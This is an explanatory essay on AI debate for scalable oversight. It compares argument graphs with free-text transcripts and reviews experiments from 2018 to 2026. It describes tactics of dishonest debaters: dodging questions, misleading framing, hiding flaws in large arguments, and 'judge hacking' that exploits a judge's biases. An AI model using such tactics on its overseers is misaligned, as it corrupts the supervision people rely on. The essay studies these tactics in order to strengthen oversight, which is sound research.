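# Argument graphs or free-text transcripts: what the judge of an AI debate should read

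## What a debate judge can be shown, and the case for structure

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question before a judge who knows less than they do. The judge, who may be a person or a weaker language model, decides which debater is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way of training AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot check for themselves. The debaters usually argue in ordinary prose. Some researchers would rather break the argument into separate claims, with links showing which claims support or rebut others. The format matters because the judge often has little to go on besides the debaters' arguments.

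The need for a weak judge comes from how developers train AI systems. People, or models standing in for them, rate a system's answers, and training pushes the system towards answers that get high ratings. This becomes a problem when the raters can no longer tell a correct answer from one that merely looks correct. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of research at OpenAI in late 2019, compares this to hiring a physicist and paying according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect answers. Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. No stronger judge is available in that situation, so debate in effect hires a second physicist to find fault with the first.

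The hope that the honest side will win rests on one claim by Irving and colleagues, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". One debater's win is the other's loss, so each has a motive to expose the other. A wrong answer has to rest on a wrong step somewhere, and an equally able opponent can point it out. The liar must then defend that step, with another falsehood if necessary, and the dispute narrows to a point small enough for the judge to check. The honest debater doesn't have to answer every point, because demonstrating one flaw is enough. The full tree of arguments about a question may be far too large for anyone to read, but a debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters are strong, the result on that path is evidence about the whole tree.

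Results so far on whether this works in practice are mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that human judges were correct 41.3 per cent of the time before a debate and 57.6 per cent after it, while weaker language models mostly made no comparable gain. They also warn of judge hacking, in which debaters learn to exploit a judge's prior beliefs and biases. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate helped a weaker model only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check rather than testimony to summarise. How the judge reads the debate therefore matters, and the format may well affect it.

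### One exchange in two formats

A transcript is the debaters' statements in ordinary prose, in the order they made them. An argument graph breaks the same dispute into separate claims, called nodes, and joins them with labeled links. A support link marks one claim as a reason to accept another, and an attack link marks one claim as a reason to reject or discount another. If every claim except the top one bears on exactly one other claim, the graph is a claim tree. A serialized graph is an argument graph written out as text, for instance as a list of claims and links, so that a language model can read it.

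Suppose two systems debate whether a town can reopen a footbridge. Debater A opens, "The footbridge is safe to reopen. An engineer inspected it in March and found no cracks in the steel." Debater B replies, "That was before the April flood, so it can't show what condition the bridge is in now." A answers, "The flood hardly matters. As far as anyone reported, the water never reached the steel." B responds, "Floods wreck bridges by washing out the riverbed around the piers, and nobody has looked at the piers since." A closes, "People have walked across that bridge for sixty years, and a qualified engineer found it sound. How much more does the town need?"

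Here is the same exchange as a claim tree.

| No. | Claim | Debater | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The footbridge is safe to reopen. | A | top claim |
| 2 | An engineer inspected it in March and found no cracks in the steel. | A | supports 1 |
| 3 | The April flood came after the inspection. | B | attacks 2 |
| 4 | The water never reached the steel. | A | attacks 3 |
| 5 | Floods wash out the riverbed around the piers, and nobody has looked at the piers since. | B | attacks 4 |
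| 6 | People have walked across the bridge for sixty years. | A | supports 1 |

A reader of the table can see at once that B's point about the piers has no reply. In the transcript, A's closing rhetoric obscures this gap, and a judge has to remember the piers to notice that A never replied. The table also lists the inspection only once, although A brought it up twice, so repeating it gives A no advantage.

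But the table also loses some information. Debater A hedged claim 4 with "as far as anyone reported", and the table omits the hedge. B disputed only whether the engineer's finding was still current, not the finding itself, but an attack link looks the same for a flat denial as for a complaint about relevance. Claim 5 combines two statements that depend on each other, and a stricter editor would have split them and weakened both. The table leaves out A's dodge at the end, which a shrewd judge might take as a sign that A had no answer. Whoever drew up the table made all these decisions, which a judge reading the transcript would make instead.

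A graph also makes it possible to compute a verdict with an argumentation semantics, a fixed rule that determines which claims in the graph stand, or how strongly. In the basic version, from Dung (1995), *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, a claim stands if every claim that attacks it is defeated. Claims with no attackers stand, and the claims they attack fall. Any claim whose attackers have all fallen then stands, and the process repeats until nothing changes. Two claims that attack only each other stay undecided. In Dung's example, one argument is that Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and the other is that he opposed pacifism because he was a Republican. The cautious version of the rule accepts neither argument, and a more permissive version allows either one but not both. Other semantics give each claim a base score, then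 adjust it for the claim's supporters and attackers to compute a numerical strength.

In the footbridge debate, nothing attacks claim 5, so it stands. Claim 4 therefore falls, claim 3 stands, and claim 2, the inspection, falls. A careful reader would agree so far. But claim 1 also stands, because B attacked only the evidence for it, and Dung's scheme has attack links but no support links. Requiring at least one surviving supporter would not change the result, since B never attacked the sixty years of foot traffic. B therefore loses despite defeating A's only serious evidence. Another semantics could reverse that result, and so could one more sentence from B.

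Real discussions are messier. Cerutti, Toniolo and Norman (2017), in *On Natural Language Generation of Formal Argumentation*, work through part of a 2012 BBC radio discussion about writing off debts. Claire Fox worried that write-offs would undermine the discipline people need in order to save. Nick Dearden agreed in some ways and mentioned how South Korea had encouraged saving. He then objected that massive write-offs had already happened, but not for the people who most needed them. In the graph, Dearden's opening remarks support Fox's point about discipline and his later ones attack it. A listener who thought of him only as her opponent could easily miss the support. Although the graph is clear enough, the permissive version of Dung's rule leaves the debate without a winner, because it yields two rival sets of surviving arguments, one containing Fox's conclusion and the other Dearden's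 objection.

### What to write, what to show, who decides

Discussions of "structured debate" tend to conflate three choices. The first is whether the debaters must write free prose or short claims, each labelled with the claim it responds to. The second is what the judge reads, which may differ from what the debaters wrote. The third is whether a person, a model or a formula gives the verdict. A format can be strict about one of these choices and loose about the others.

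Debaters can write free text while the judge reads a graph. This requires building the graph from the finished prose, a step called extraction. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, describe systems of several language models that do the whole extraction, classifying the components of a text and then connecting them. A judge can also read plain text taken from a graph. The tests in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) start from debates that already exist as graphs, remove every support and attack link, and present only the arguments, in their order of appearance. The judging model then has to work out which arguments respond to which.

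A study can also keep the arguments fixed and vary how the verdict is reached. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, had a language model generate arguments from the transcripts of existing debates. They then obtained verdicts on those arguments from a model that read only their text, from a model that also read the links between them, and from a formula. Because the arguments were the same each time, their wording cannot explain a difference between the verdicts. However, the model that read the links was also given estimates of each argument's strength and a prior score for the answer, so a gain there could come mostly from these numbers rather than from the graph.

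The choices are not wholly independent. A formula of this kind can only compute a verdict from a graph, and if the debaters did not write the graph, whoever extracts it from their prose influences the verdict. If the extractor in the footbridge debate had drawn B's remark about the piers as a direct attack on claim 1, Dung's rule would have given B the win.

### The case for structure and the objections to it

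Four premises carry the case for structure, and they do not all recommend the same thing.

The most modest reason for structure is that judges follow an argument better when its links are explicit. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of a hundred statements whose judge can understand only three at a time. They argue that this judge could still check each step locally but might well make more mistakes. If the links were marked, the judge would at least know which three statements to look at together. This supports showing the judge a graph but has no bearing on how the debaters should write. It is also open to dispute, since Cerutti and colleagues hold that producing and reading argument graphs takes significant training, whereas people are already trained in prose.

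Better comprehension would do little for an overseer unless it led to better verdicts, and a judge can understand a bad argument perfectly well. The case for structure therefore also depends on structure making verdicts more accurate, or at least more repeatable. Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong. A fixed formula like Dung's always returns the same verdict on the same graph, including the dubious verdict in the footbridge example. If the verdicts are used as a training signal, a consistent error may be worse than a random one, because the debaters can learn to rely on it.

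A graph can also remove some of the debaters' style. The table has no node for A's closing question, "How much more does the town need?", or for A's confident tone. If judges decide on the claims and links alone, eloquence should count for less and substance for more. *GRASP* (2026), a work on ranking arguments, has a similar aim and uses machine-written debates to isolate attack and defence from rhetoric and style. How much a graph reduces the influence of style depends on who words the claims. Debaters who write their own nodes can still write them persuasively, while an extractor who rewords them may remove a necessary qualification along with the persuasive language.

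The remaining premise is that structure holds debaters to what they said. Barnes and colleagues moved away from free prose because their dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or changed the subject, and judges lost track of which objections had been answered. If the rules require A to state claim 4 as a claim, and then either defend it against the point about the piers or give it up, A cannot just move on to the sixty years of pedestrians. But this premise is about what debaters write, so someone could accept it in full and still let the judge read a prose transcript and decide freely. A debater who has committed to a short claim can also dispute later what it meant.

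There are two main objections to this. The first is that some good arguments lose their force when they are split into separate claims. A case may rest on a dozen weak signs that convince only in combination, and an opponent who takes them one at a time can make each look negligible. Irving and colleagues noticed this problem in debate itself, because a debate follows one line of evidence and many judgements require weighing several. They propose that one side summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they are unsure whether it works in general. They also suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. A graph that contains only claims and links has no place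 to record that confidence. In prose, a debater can at least write that no single item proves much and explain why the items matter together, though a judge may still not weigh them well.

The other objection is that a debater can exploit formal rules. In the format that Barnes and colleagues had reached by the end of 2019, an argument counted as correct if the opponent could not point to a flaw in it. A dishonest debater could therefore present a very large argument with a small flaw somewhere inside, and the honest opponent might be sure that it was wrong but still lose because they could not find the flaw. The footbridge debate shows a cruder version, in which an irrelevant remark survives because nobody used a statement to answer it. A formula that counts every unanswered claim as standing would accept the remark about sixty years of foot traffic, which a person reading the transcript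 could dismiss as irrelevant. A could also have added twenty more such remarks, and B would have had to answer each one separately.

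## How debate experiments moved between free text and structure

In the original 2018 proposal, debaters took turns making short statements. OpenAI researchers tried prose debates with people in 2019, found them unreliable and wrote strict rules about claims and objections. By 2023 a group at New York University had gone back to prose, and most later experiments have also used it. Each group gave reasons for its format, but the questions, judges and evidence changed too, so it is hard to tell how much the format mattered.

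### One path through a tree

In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, each debater gives its own answer instead of being assigned a side, and both may give the same answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind. Neither mentions Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, although both are relevant to the choice. A debater who switches to a new line of argument loses. If Alice had responded to Bali by proposing Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali was already a good enough reply to Alaska.

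The debaters write prose, but each statement has to answer the one before it, which keeps a debate to one path through the tree of possible arguments. Nobody writes down the rest of the tree. Beth Barnes, one of the main researchers on OpenAI's later experiments, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the two models "have this tree in their heads".

Irving and colleagues use the problem of counting the prime numbers below some enormous number to show why a path can be enough. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two halves must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Each round halves the range, so a range of 2ⁿ numbers takes about n rounds. More generally,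 they prove that a judge with modest computing power can settle any problem in the class PSPACE this way, provided both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question, however long the computation takes. They offer this as an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach that limit.

The method works for primes because every statement is exact, so Alice cannot later claim she meant a different total. Ordinary sentences about passports or physics leave more room for reinterpretation, and Irving and colleagues did not run formal experiments in ordinary language. Their one full experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two programs argued for different digits by revealing one pixel at a time to a judge, a small neural network that saw only six pixels. Given six random pixels, the judge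 named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. Even in this game without words, much depended on whether the dishonest program had to commit to a claim. The honest program won 88.9 per cent of games when the dishonest one had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4 per cent when the dishonest one could adapt its lie to the state of play.

### What went wrong with prose in 2019

Barnes and colleagues tested debate with people in every role. Debaters who understood a question stood in for capable AI systems, and one of them had to defend a wrong answer. At first the debaters alternated free-text statements of up to 350 characters. The researchers planned to show these transcripts to large numbers of paid online workers and compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines. The baselines were the workers' accuracy with no help and their accuracy after reading a single explanation, which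 might be correct or incorrect.

The workers tended to rush, so the researchers switched to better judges who could also interact with the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. This persuaded the researchers that the procedure itself was at fault.

They also set a harder target. Judges should pick the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate, and participants should feel that the dishonest side was at a fundamental disadvantage. In theory, honesty has a systematic advantage in debate, so a small statistical edge over a baseline would not have reassured them. The target was also quicker to check, which let them revise the rules more often.

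Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a firm grasp of concepts but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The researchers looked for questions that attentive judges often got wrong, that debaters reliably got right, and that no single argument could settle. They had also tried questions about a written text that the debaters could read in full and the judge could see only in short quotations. They chose physics partly because it forced judges to deal with unfamiliar concepts, which they expected debate would eventually have to handle.

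A debate about a melting iceberg shows how the dishonest debaters evaded questions. The honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater asked what "density varying" meant, then asked why the honest debater gave the same answer for two different cases. Each move looks reasonable on its own, but by then the conversation had moved on from the original question. In many debates, both sides ended up restating their most appealing point.

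Dishonest debaters could also frame the discussion by breaking a problem down in a misleading way, then making claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they spent the debate attacking that framing than when they presented their own case.

These failures all arose because the original proposal, by Irving and colleagues, assumed that a debater who leaves the current line of argument loses. In a free-text debate, the judge has to notice the departure, decide that it was not a legitimate clarification and remember the point that went unanswered. When judges failed to do this, the debate did not follow a path down the tree of arguments as the proposal had assumed.

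### The rules that replaced it

The team considered formal styles of argument, commitments made in advance, and ways of narrowing a debate to one part of an argument. By the end of 2019 they had combined several of these ideas into a set of debate rules.

1. Both debaters write their arguments at the same time. Each supports a position with two to four claims, and the position and claims together may take up no more than 250 characters, or roughly forty words.
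2. Both debaters then write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time and within 250 characters. An objection can target one claim or the way the claims fit together.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections they have received. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument it was aimed at.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. One debater now defends the disputed claim and the other defends the objection to it. This step is the recursion.
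5. The debate stops when it reaches a fixed number of rounds or when no challenged objections remain. The judge decides whether the last claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection added or without it, and whoever wins that decision wins the whole debate.

When both debaters write at the same time, neither has the advantage of going first or last. Both also have to build a case, so the honest debater cannot end up only attacking. The rules did not specify who chooses the objection for the next round, so the team let the dishonest debater choose, to be conservative.

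Barnes and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a small version of the prime-counting problem. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest debater objects that there are eight. The next round covers the numbers up to 10, where the dishonest debater counts five primes and the honest one counts four. The third round covers the numbers between 5 and 10, where the dishonest debater counts two primes and the honest debater only one. The judge now has to check only a handful of numbers, and 7 is the only prime among them. However, the word "between" leaves open whether 5 counts. The team added cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of the opponent, to deal with such shifts in meaning.

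The rules strictly limit what debaters write, but a human judge still reads text and gives the verdict. The judge receives one document that briefly lays out the opposing positions, supporting claims and objections from each round. The judge should concentrate on the last round but may read the earlier ones, because the last dispute is not fully self-contained. A claim of a few words can be hard to understand without the argument it came from.

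The judge is also told to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. Anything both debaters accept therefore counts as true, and a debater whom the other catches in a clear lie should lose. Barnes and colleagues thought that looking for evidence of a lie would be much easier than weighing two whole cases against each other. They acknowledged that both AI systems could lie in a given debate, but argued that honesty is still the best strategy to learn if the honest side wins whenever there is one.

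They were less sure what the judge should infer from a concession. If a debate ended because one side had conceded everything, the rules required the judge to assume that each conceded objection would probably have succeeded. The team was fairly certain this was wrong. Suppose a dishonest debater has a 10 per cent chance of winning. Any objection with a better chance than that is worth making, and the honest debater, who is winning comfortably, may concede it to avoid the risk of a new round. The concession would then be a tactical choice and poor evidence of whether the objection was sound.

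Barnes and colleagues considered this the most promising set of rules they had, although arguments too large for either debater to understand remained an open problem. They reached that view through repeated trials, mostly within their own team, and by then they had deliberately given up statistical comparisons with a baseline. Their account is good evidence that prose debates can fail in particular ways, but much weaker evidence that the structured rules gave more accurate verdicts, because they did not measure the two formats against each other.

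### The return to prose

The next experiments used the kind of task that OpenAI had set aside. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues ran debates of one and two turns about long stories, and found no significant improvement in the judges' accuracy. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) suggest some reasons for this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The judges had 90 seconds to look at the story themselves, so they may have paid little attention to the debaters. The debaters also never had to defend their arguments for long.

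Michael and colleagues changed both conditions. They used difficult reading-comprehension questions about science fiction stories, and the judge could not see the story. Two debaters who had read it defended different answers, one right and one wrong. Each turn allowed 750 characters of ordinary prose, including up to 250 characters of quotation from the story. The software marked these quotations as verbatim, so the judge knew they were not invented. After two simultaneous opening statements, the judge and the debaters took turns. The judge could ask questions, demand a response to a particular point and say which way they were leaning, and decided when to end the debate.

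Judges reported a probability instead of just naming a winner. Their score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability they gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who never asked for another round scored −1 at 50 per cent and 0 if certain and correct. This rewarded judges for reporting their real confidence and gave them a small incentive to keep the debate short.

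The study compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert who defends an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 human debates and 74 per cent of 96 human consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the advantage disappeared, and judges were right in 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less useful evidence than people did and often failed to engage with its opponent's arguments.

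Prose had not stopped causing trouble. Judges made about 25 mistakes in the human debates. In 38 per cent of these the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 21 per cent one debater failed to respond to the other. Those are the problems that had driven OpenAI away from free text, though 21 per cent here means only about five debates. A list of unanswered claims might have helped with some of them. It would not have helped in the largest group of errors, 46 per cent, where the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story. (Some debates had more than one kind of error.)

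The judge's questions seem to have served part of the purpose of OpenAI's rules. In pilot debates without questions from the judge, debaters could not tell whether they had dealt with a point and kept arguing it, while nobody cleared up the judges' basic confusions. A judge who can say "you still haven't answered this" enforces the same duty to respond as the rules did, but only where it matters to the verdict. The interface also added a little structure by listing the debaters' quotations beside the transcript in the order they appeared in the story, which helped judges see how the evidence fitted together in longer debates.

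Michael and colleagues recommend that future debates stay in free text and that judges base their verdicts on the entire transcript. They contrast this with the recursive structure of the OpenAI experiments, where the verdict depended on the final round. Sam Bowman, one of the researchers on the project, explained the choice in a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a few weeks after the results came out. He described "unstructured dialogue" as a departure from earlier work, and said that judges should give a confident verdict only if they have seen a fully satisfactory case for one answer. If debater A argues better than debater B but leaves questions open, the judge should report 50 per cent. Bowman was content for many debates to end this way as long as the confident verdicts were right.

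This standard removes much of the need for recursion. OpenAI wanted a judge to trust the result of an argument too large to read, based on one small dispute within it. Bowman's judge has to see the whole argument, and he expected that a successful case would often come close to a proof. He acknowledged that his approach does not work if even the simplest argument for the correct answer is too complex for any human judge. Irving and colleagues had hoped to reach exactly those cases, so the two formats partly addressed different problems. Even within this limit, Bowman thought the method needed improvement. After months of practice, judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6 or 7 per cent of the questions.

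The best-known experiments of 2024, summarised by Carro and colleagues, replaced the human debaters with language models and kept the debates in free text. Khan and colleagues (2024) gave the debaters a source text that the judge could not see, and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges. Optimising the debaters to be more persuasive improved the results further. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested debates in which the debaters had no private information, and found that these did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question alone. The difference suggests that free-text debate is most useful when the debaters can show the judge something new, such as a passage from a hidden text, and less useful when they can only offer better reasoning.

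### People and models as judges in 2025 and 2026

In the story experiments, judges began with no opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 participants judge factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already disagreed. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim in prose for three rounds, citing reference sources, and the judge could question either one. The researchers collected 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

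Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with consultancy. Debate improved accuracy by about 7 percentage points both for participants with mainstream views and for sceptics. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate did most for the mainstream group, who finished 15.2 points ahead of their counterparts in consultancy. For sceptics the lead was 4.7 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.2). The mainstream gap was larger because consultancy lowered that group's accuracy from 63.4 to 55.9 per cent, while sceptics improved under it. Debate seems to have helped the mainstream group at least as much by protecting them from a misleading adviser as by teaching them something.

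In the same study, GPT-4o-era models looked promising as judges. Models prompted to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 per cent accuracy, against 70.1 per cent for the human judges. The October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, which used much stronger debaters, is less encouraging about model judges.

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, writing at the same time, with three turns each of at most 100 words. The human experiments involved 507 people, about half of whom started with a false general belief about the topic. Each participant judged only one debate or consultancy. They chose a statement, read the finished debate and chose again, and they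 could not question the debaters.

The debaters wrote prose, but each had to keep to a line of reasoning that matched an assigned general view of the topic. The researchers feared that models trained to be truthful would otherwise use ambiguous wording to drift towards a shared position. This requirement was a mild version of the commitments that OpenAI had tried to impose, and it applied only to what the debaters wrote.

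The table gives accuracy before and after a debate. The models received no instructions beforehand about what to believe. The last column gives the probability of a change at least this large if debate had no effect.

| Judge | Before debate (%) | After debate (%) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 1.0 |
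| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | below 0.01 |

People's accuracy improved the most, but it still ended well below every model's starting accuracy in the table. A model that is already right nine times out of ten has little room to improve and much more room to get worse. Carro and colleagues partly dealt with this by instructing models to hold true or false general beliefs, which lowered their initial accuracy to about 50 per cent. GPT-4o then rose from 53.8 to 60.9 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3 to 60.1 per cent, both statistically significant gains. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. So the title's claim that weaker models do not correct their judgements holds for most of the models tested, but not all. Instructing a model to believe something false is also a poor substitute for a person's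 actual conviction.

The human result also needs some caution, because the debate group started ten points behind the consultancy group, which went from 51.3 per cent to 48.8 per cent. Some of the debate group's improvement may be recovery from an unlucky start. In a further experiment, people judged a different claim on the same topic after the debate, and their accuracy of 58.4 per cent was not reliably better than chance. Combining several people's verdicts looked more useful. When the researchers weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Letting groups discuss the debate brought no further improvement.

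Both the COVID-19 study and this one had the debaters answer each other over several rounds. Elasky and colleagues tested whether these exchanges matter, using code and logic problems whose answers a program can verify. Removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference. A single independent critique of the proposed answer gave the judge most of the benefit of a full debate, with less computation. However, in the two model pairings where debate did not help, having a critic made the judges less likely to check the answer themselves, by tens of percentage points. If these results extend to other subjects, a shorter exchange may avoid the problem that detailed rules for many rounds of reply are meant to solve. That is a large assumption, because code and logic are unusually easy to check, and OpenAI chose its physics puzzles because they were not easy to check.

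### The comparison nobody seems to have run

None of these experiments shows whether structure helps, because none varied structure while keeping everything else the same. A limited search, mainly of papers since June 2025, found no study that ran the same questions, debaters and judges in both formats. Han and colleagues hold the arguments fixed and change what the judging model reads, but their debaters do not write under separate rules for each format.

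OpenAI's failures with prose in 2019 are hard to compare directly with New York University's success in 2023 because the two groups had different standards of success. OpenAI wanted more than 90 per cent correct verdicts in ten minutes. Michael and colleagues at New York University counted 84 per cent accuracy as a success because it beat consultancy. That score would have missed OpenAI's target, although they estimated that flawed questions limited the best possible score in their study to about 92.5 per cent.

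The tasks also differed, since a quotation can settle what happened in a story but not why water rises or falls around melting ice. Michael and colleagues point out that the OpenAI debates lacked both this kind of evidence and interaction with the judge. The lack of interaction applies more to the structured rules than to the free-text trials, where OpenAI's better judges could interact with the debaters and the debates still failed. Verified evidence is therefore the more likely explanation for the later success, though the debaters' skill and months of practice may also have contributed.

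A direct test could reuse the story questions, with the same debaters, judges and verified quotations in both formats. Half of the debates would run in free text and half under OpenAI's rules. Judges in both halves would need the same reading time and the same right to ask questions, since a difference in either could also affect accuracy.

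## Whether people understand an argument better as a graph

Experiments on debate have not settled whether structure helps, but researchers have long tested graphs against prose on ordinary readers, mostly students. Some studies test whether drawing graphs teaches people to reason. Others test how well readers remember or understand a graph someone else drew, or how strong they think its claims are. A debate judge has to decide which side is right, and someone could do well on all of these tests and still choose the wrong side.

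### Learning to reason by drawing graphs

Some of the largest gains come from teaching. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) reports on a 12-week university seminar in which students used software to draw the structure of arguments from philosophy papers. Their scores on logical reasoning tests from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools, improved more than those of a control group, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.71. Cohen's d expresses a difference between groups in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. Markers who did not know which course each essay came from also scored the seminar students' final essays higher than those from a parallel lecture course (d = 0.87).

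In this quasi-experiment, the researchers did not assign students to the seminar at random, so keener students may have chosen it. Seminar students also did problem sets and received individual feedback every week, which could have helped them whatever method they were practising. The wider evidence has similar weaknesses. In *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, Davies, Barnett and van Gelder describe benefits for university students and intelligence analysts, but some of the studies they draw on compare a course with benchmarks from other reviews instead of a control group.

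Even if drawing graphs caused all of the gains, they do not show that a judge should read a graph. LSAT questions are written in prose, so the seminar students had become better at analysing prose arguments. A judge with that training might manage well with a transcript.

### Reading a finished map

An argument map is an argument graph drawn as boxes and arrows, usually with colours and labels marking reasons and objections. Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2010), in *The evaluation of argument mapping as a learning tool*, gave 400 students ten minutes to study an argument about whether computers can think, either as text or as a map. The map readers remembered more of the argument but did not understand it any better.

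The same researchers repeated the comparison with 131 students and a 30-claim version of the argument in *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2013). In the memory test, students saw a statement followed by "because" or "but" and had to supply the missing reason or objection. Students who worked in a lecture hall averaged 8.0 out of 28 after reading the map and 5.8 after reading the text. Those who worked alone in a booth averaged 6.2 and 4.3. The advantage was about half a standard deviation in both settings (partial η² = 0.09, meaning that the format explained about 9 per cent of the variation left after accounting for other factors). The map improved recall, but even the better group of map readers scored less than a third of the available marks.

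The comprehension test was closer to a judge's task. Students had to say whether each of twelve claims supported or refuted the central claim that computers can think, so guessing would give an average of 6. Map readers averaged 6.6 in the lecture hall and 6.5 in the booths, while text readers averaged 7.1 and 7.4. The small difference in favour of text could easily be due to chance, but the map did not produce the improvement that Dwyer and colleagues had predicted.

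They suggest that students who expected a test may have read to memorise rather than to understand. They also point out that people have read prose all their lives, but these students had only one 50-minute lecture introducing maps. Another possible reason is that a map shows how a claim bears on the claim directly above it, while the test asked about the claim at the top. In the footbridge debate, claim 5 attacks claim 4, which attacks claim 3, which attacks claim 2, which supports reopening the bridge. The table labels every link correctly, but a reader still has to follow the links all the way up to see that claim 5 counts against reopening.

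Students took both tests without the reading material. A debate judge can keep the document while deciding, so better recall matters less to a judge than it did to these students. A judge might also understand the argument better than the students' poor comprehension scores suggest, since a judge could trace the links again when asked about a particular claim.

A further experiment suggests that a diagram may not be essential. All 136 students read a text that argued for and against a US Supreme Court decision on the right to bear arms. They then spent 20 minutes filling twelve gaps in a map, filling twelve gaps in a hierarchical outline, or summarising the text on a blank page. On a memory test scored out of 24, the map group averaged 9.4, the outline group 7.8 and the summary group 4.8. The difference between maps and outlines was not statistically significant, and Dwyer and colleagues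 think that the hierarchy may matter more than the layout. The comparison with summaries is a little unfair, because the other two groups received most of the structure ready-made. Still, if an outline provides most of the benefit of a map, a debate judge could read an indented list of claims instead of a diagram.

### More claims and missing context

Dwyer and colleagues expected graphs to help most with long arguments, which are the hardest to keep in mind, but they found signs of the opposite. In another of their 2013 experiments, 286 students had fifteen minutes to study a 30-claim or 50-claim version of an argument that aggression has biological causes. The scores below are out of 24.

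| Format | 30 claims | 50 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 7.8 | 5.3 |
| Map | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The map's advantage fell from about 3 points to just over 1, though the fall could be due to chance. Map readers who studied 50 claims remembered less than text readers who studied 30. When 199 of the students retook the test a week later, the map readers no longer had a significant advantage. The result after a week hardly matters to a judge who decides immediately, but the effect of length does, because the hundred-statement debate that Irving and colleagues imagined is twice as long as the larger map. Dwyer and colleagues conclude that readers can absorb only so many claims in a short time, whatever the format.

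One argument for maps is that they save readers from searching. In prose, an objection may be several paragraphs away from the claim it answers, and readers must connect the two themselves. A map puts them next to each other. But Dwyer and colleagues also cite research showing that people learn less when they must keep switching between a text and a figure. They warn that a diagram that only gives an overview of a separate text can add to the reader's work.

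Graphs of debates can easily become overviews of this kind. Claim 4 in the footbridge table leaves out A's hedge. To recover it, a judge has to find A's sentence in the transcript, understand it in context and then return to the right place in the graph. Putting A's whole sentence in the table would avoid these steps, but doing so for every claim would make the graph almost as long as the transcript.

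A moderate amount of structure may therefore work best. Colen, Cnossen and Verheij compared several levels of graphical structure in software for solving legal cases, in *How much logical structure is helpful in content-based argumentation software*. They found that adding logical structure significantly improved people's performance, but found no evidence in favour of the extensive structure that several programs of the time used. Solving a case also resembles judging a debate more than recalling a list of reasons does.

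### Whether a graph makes people follow formal rules

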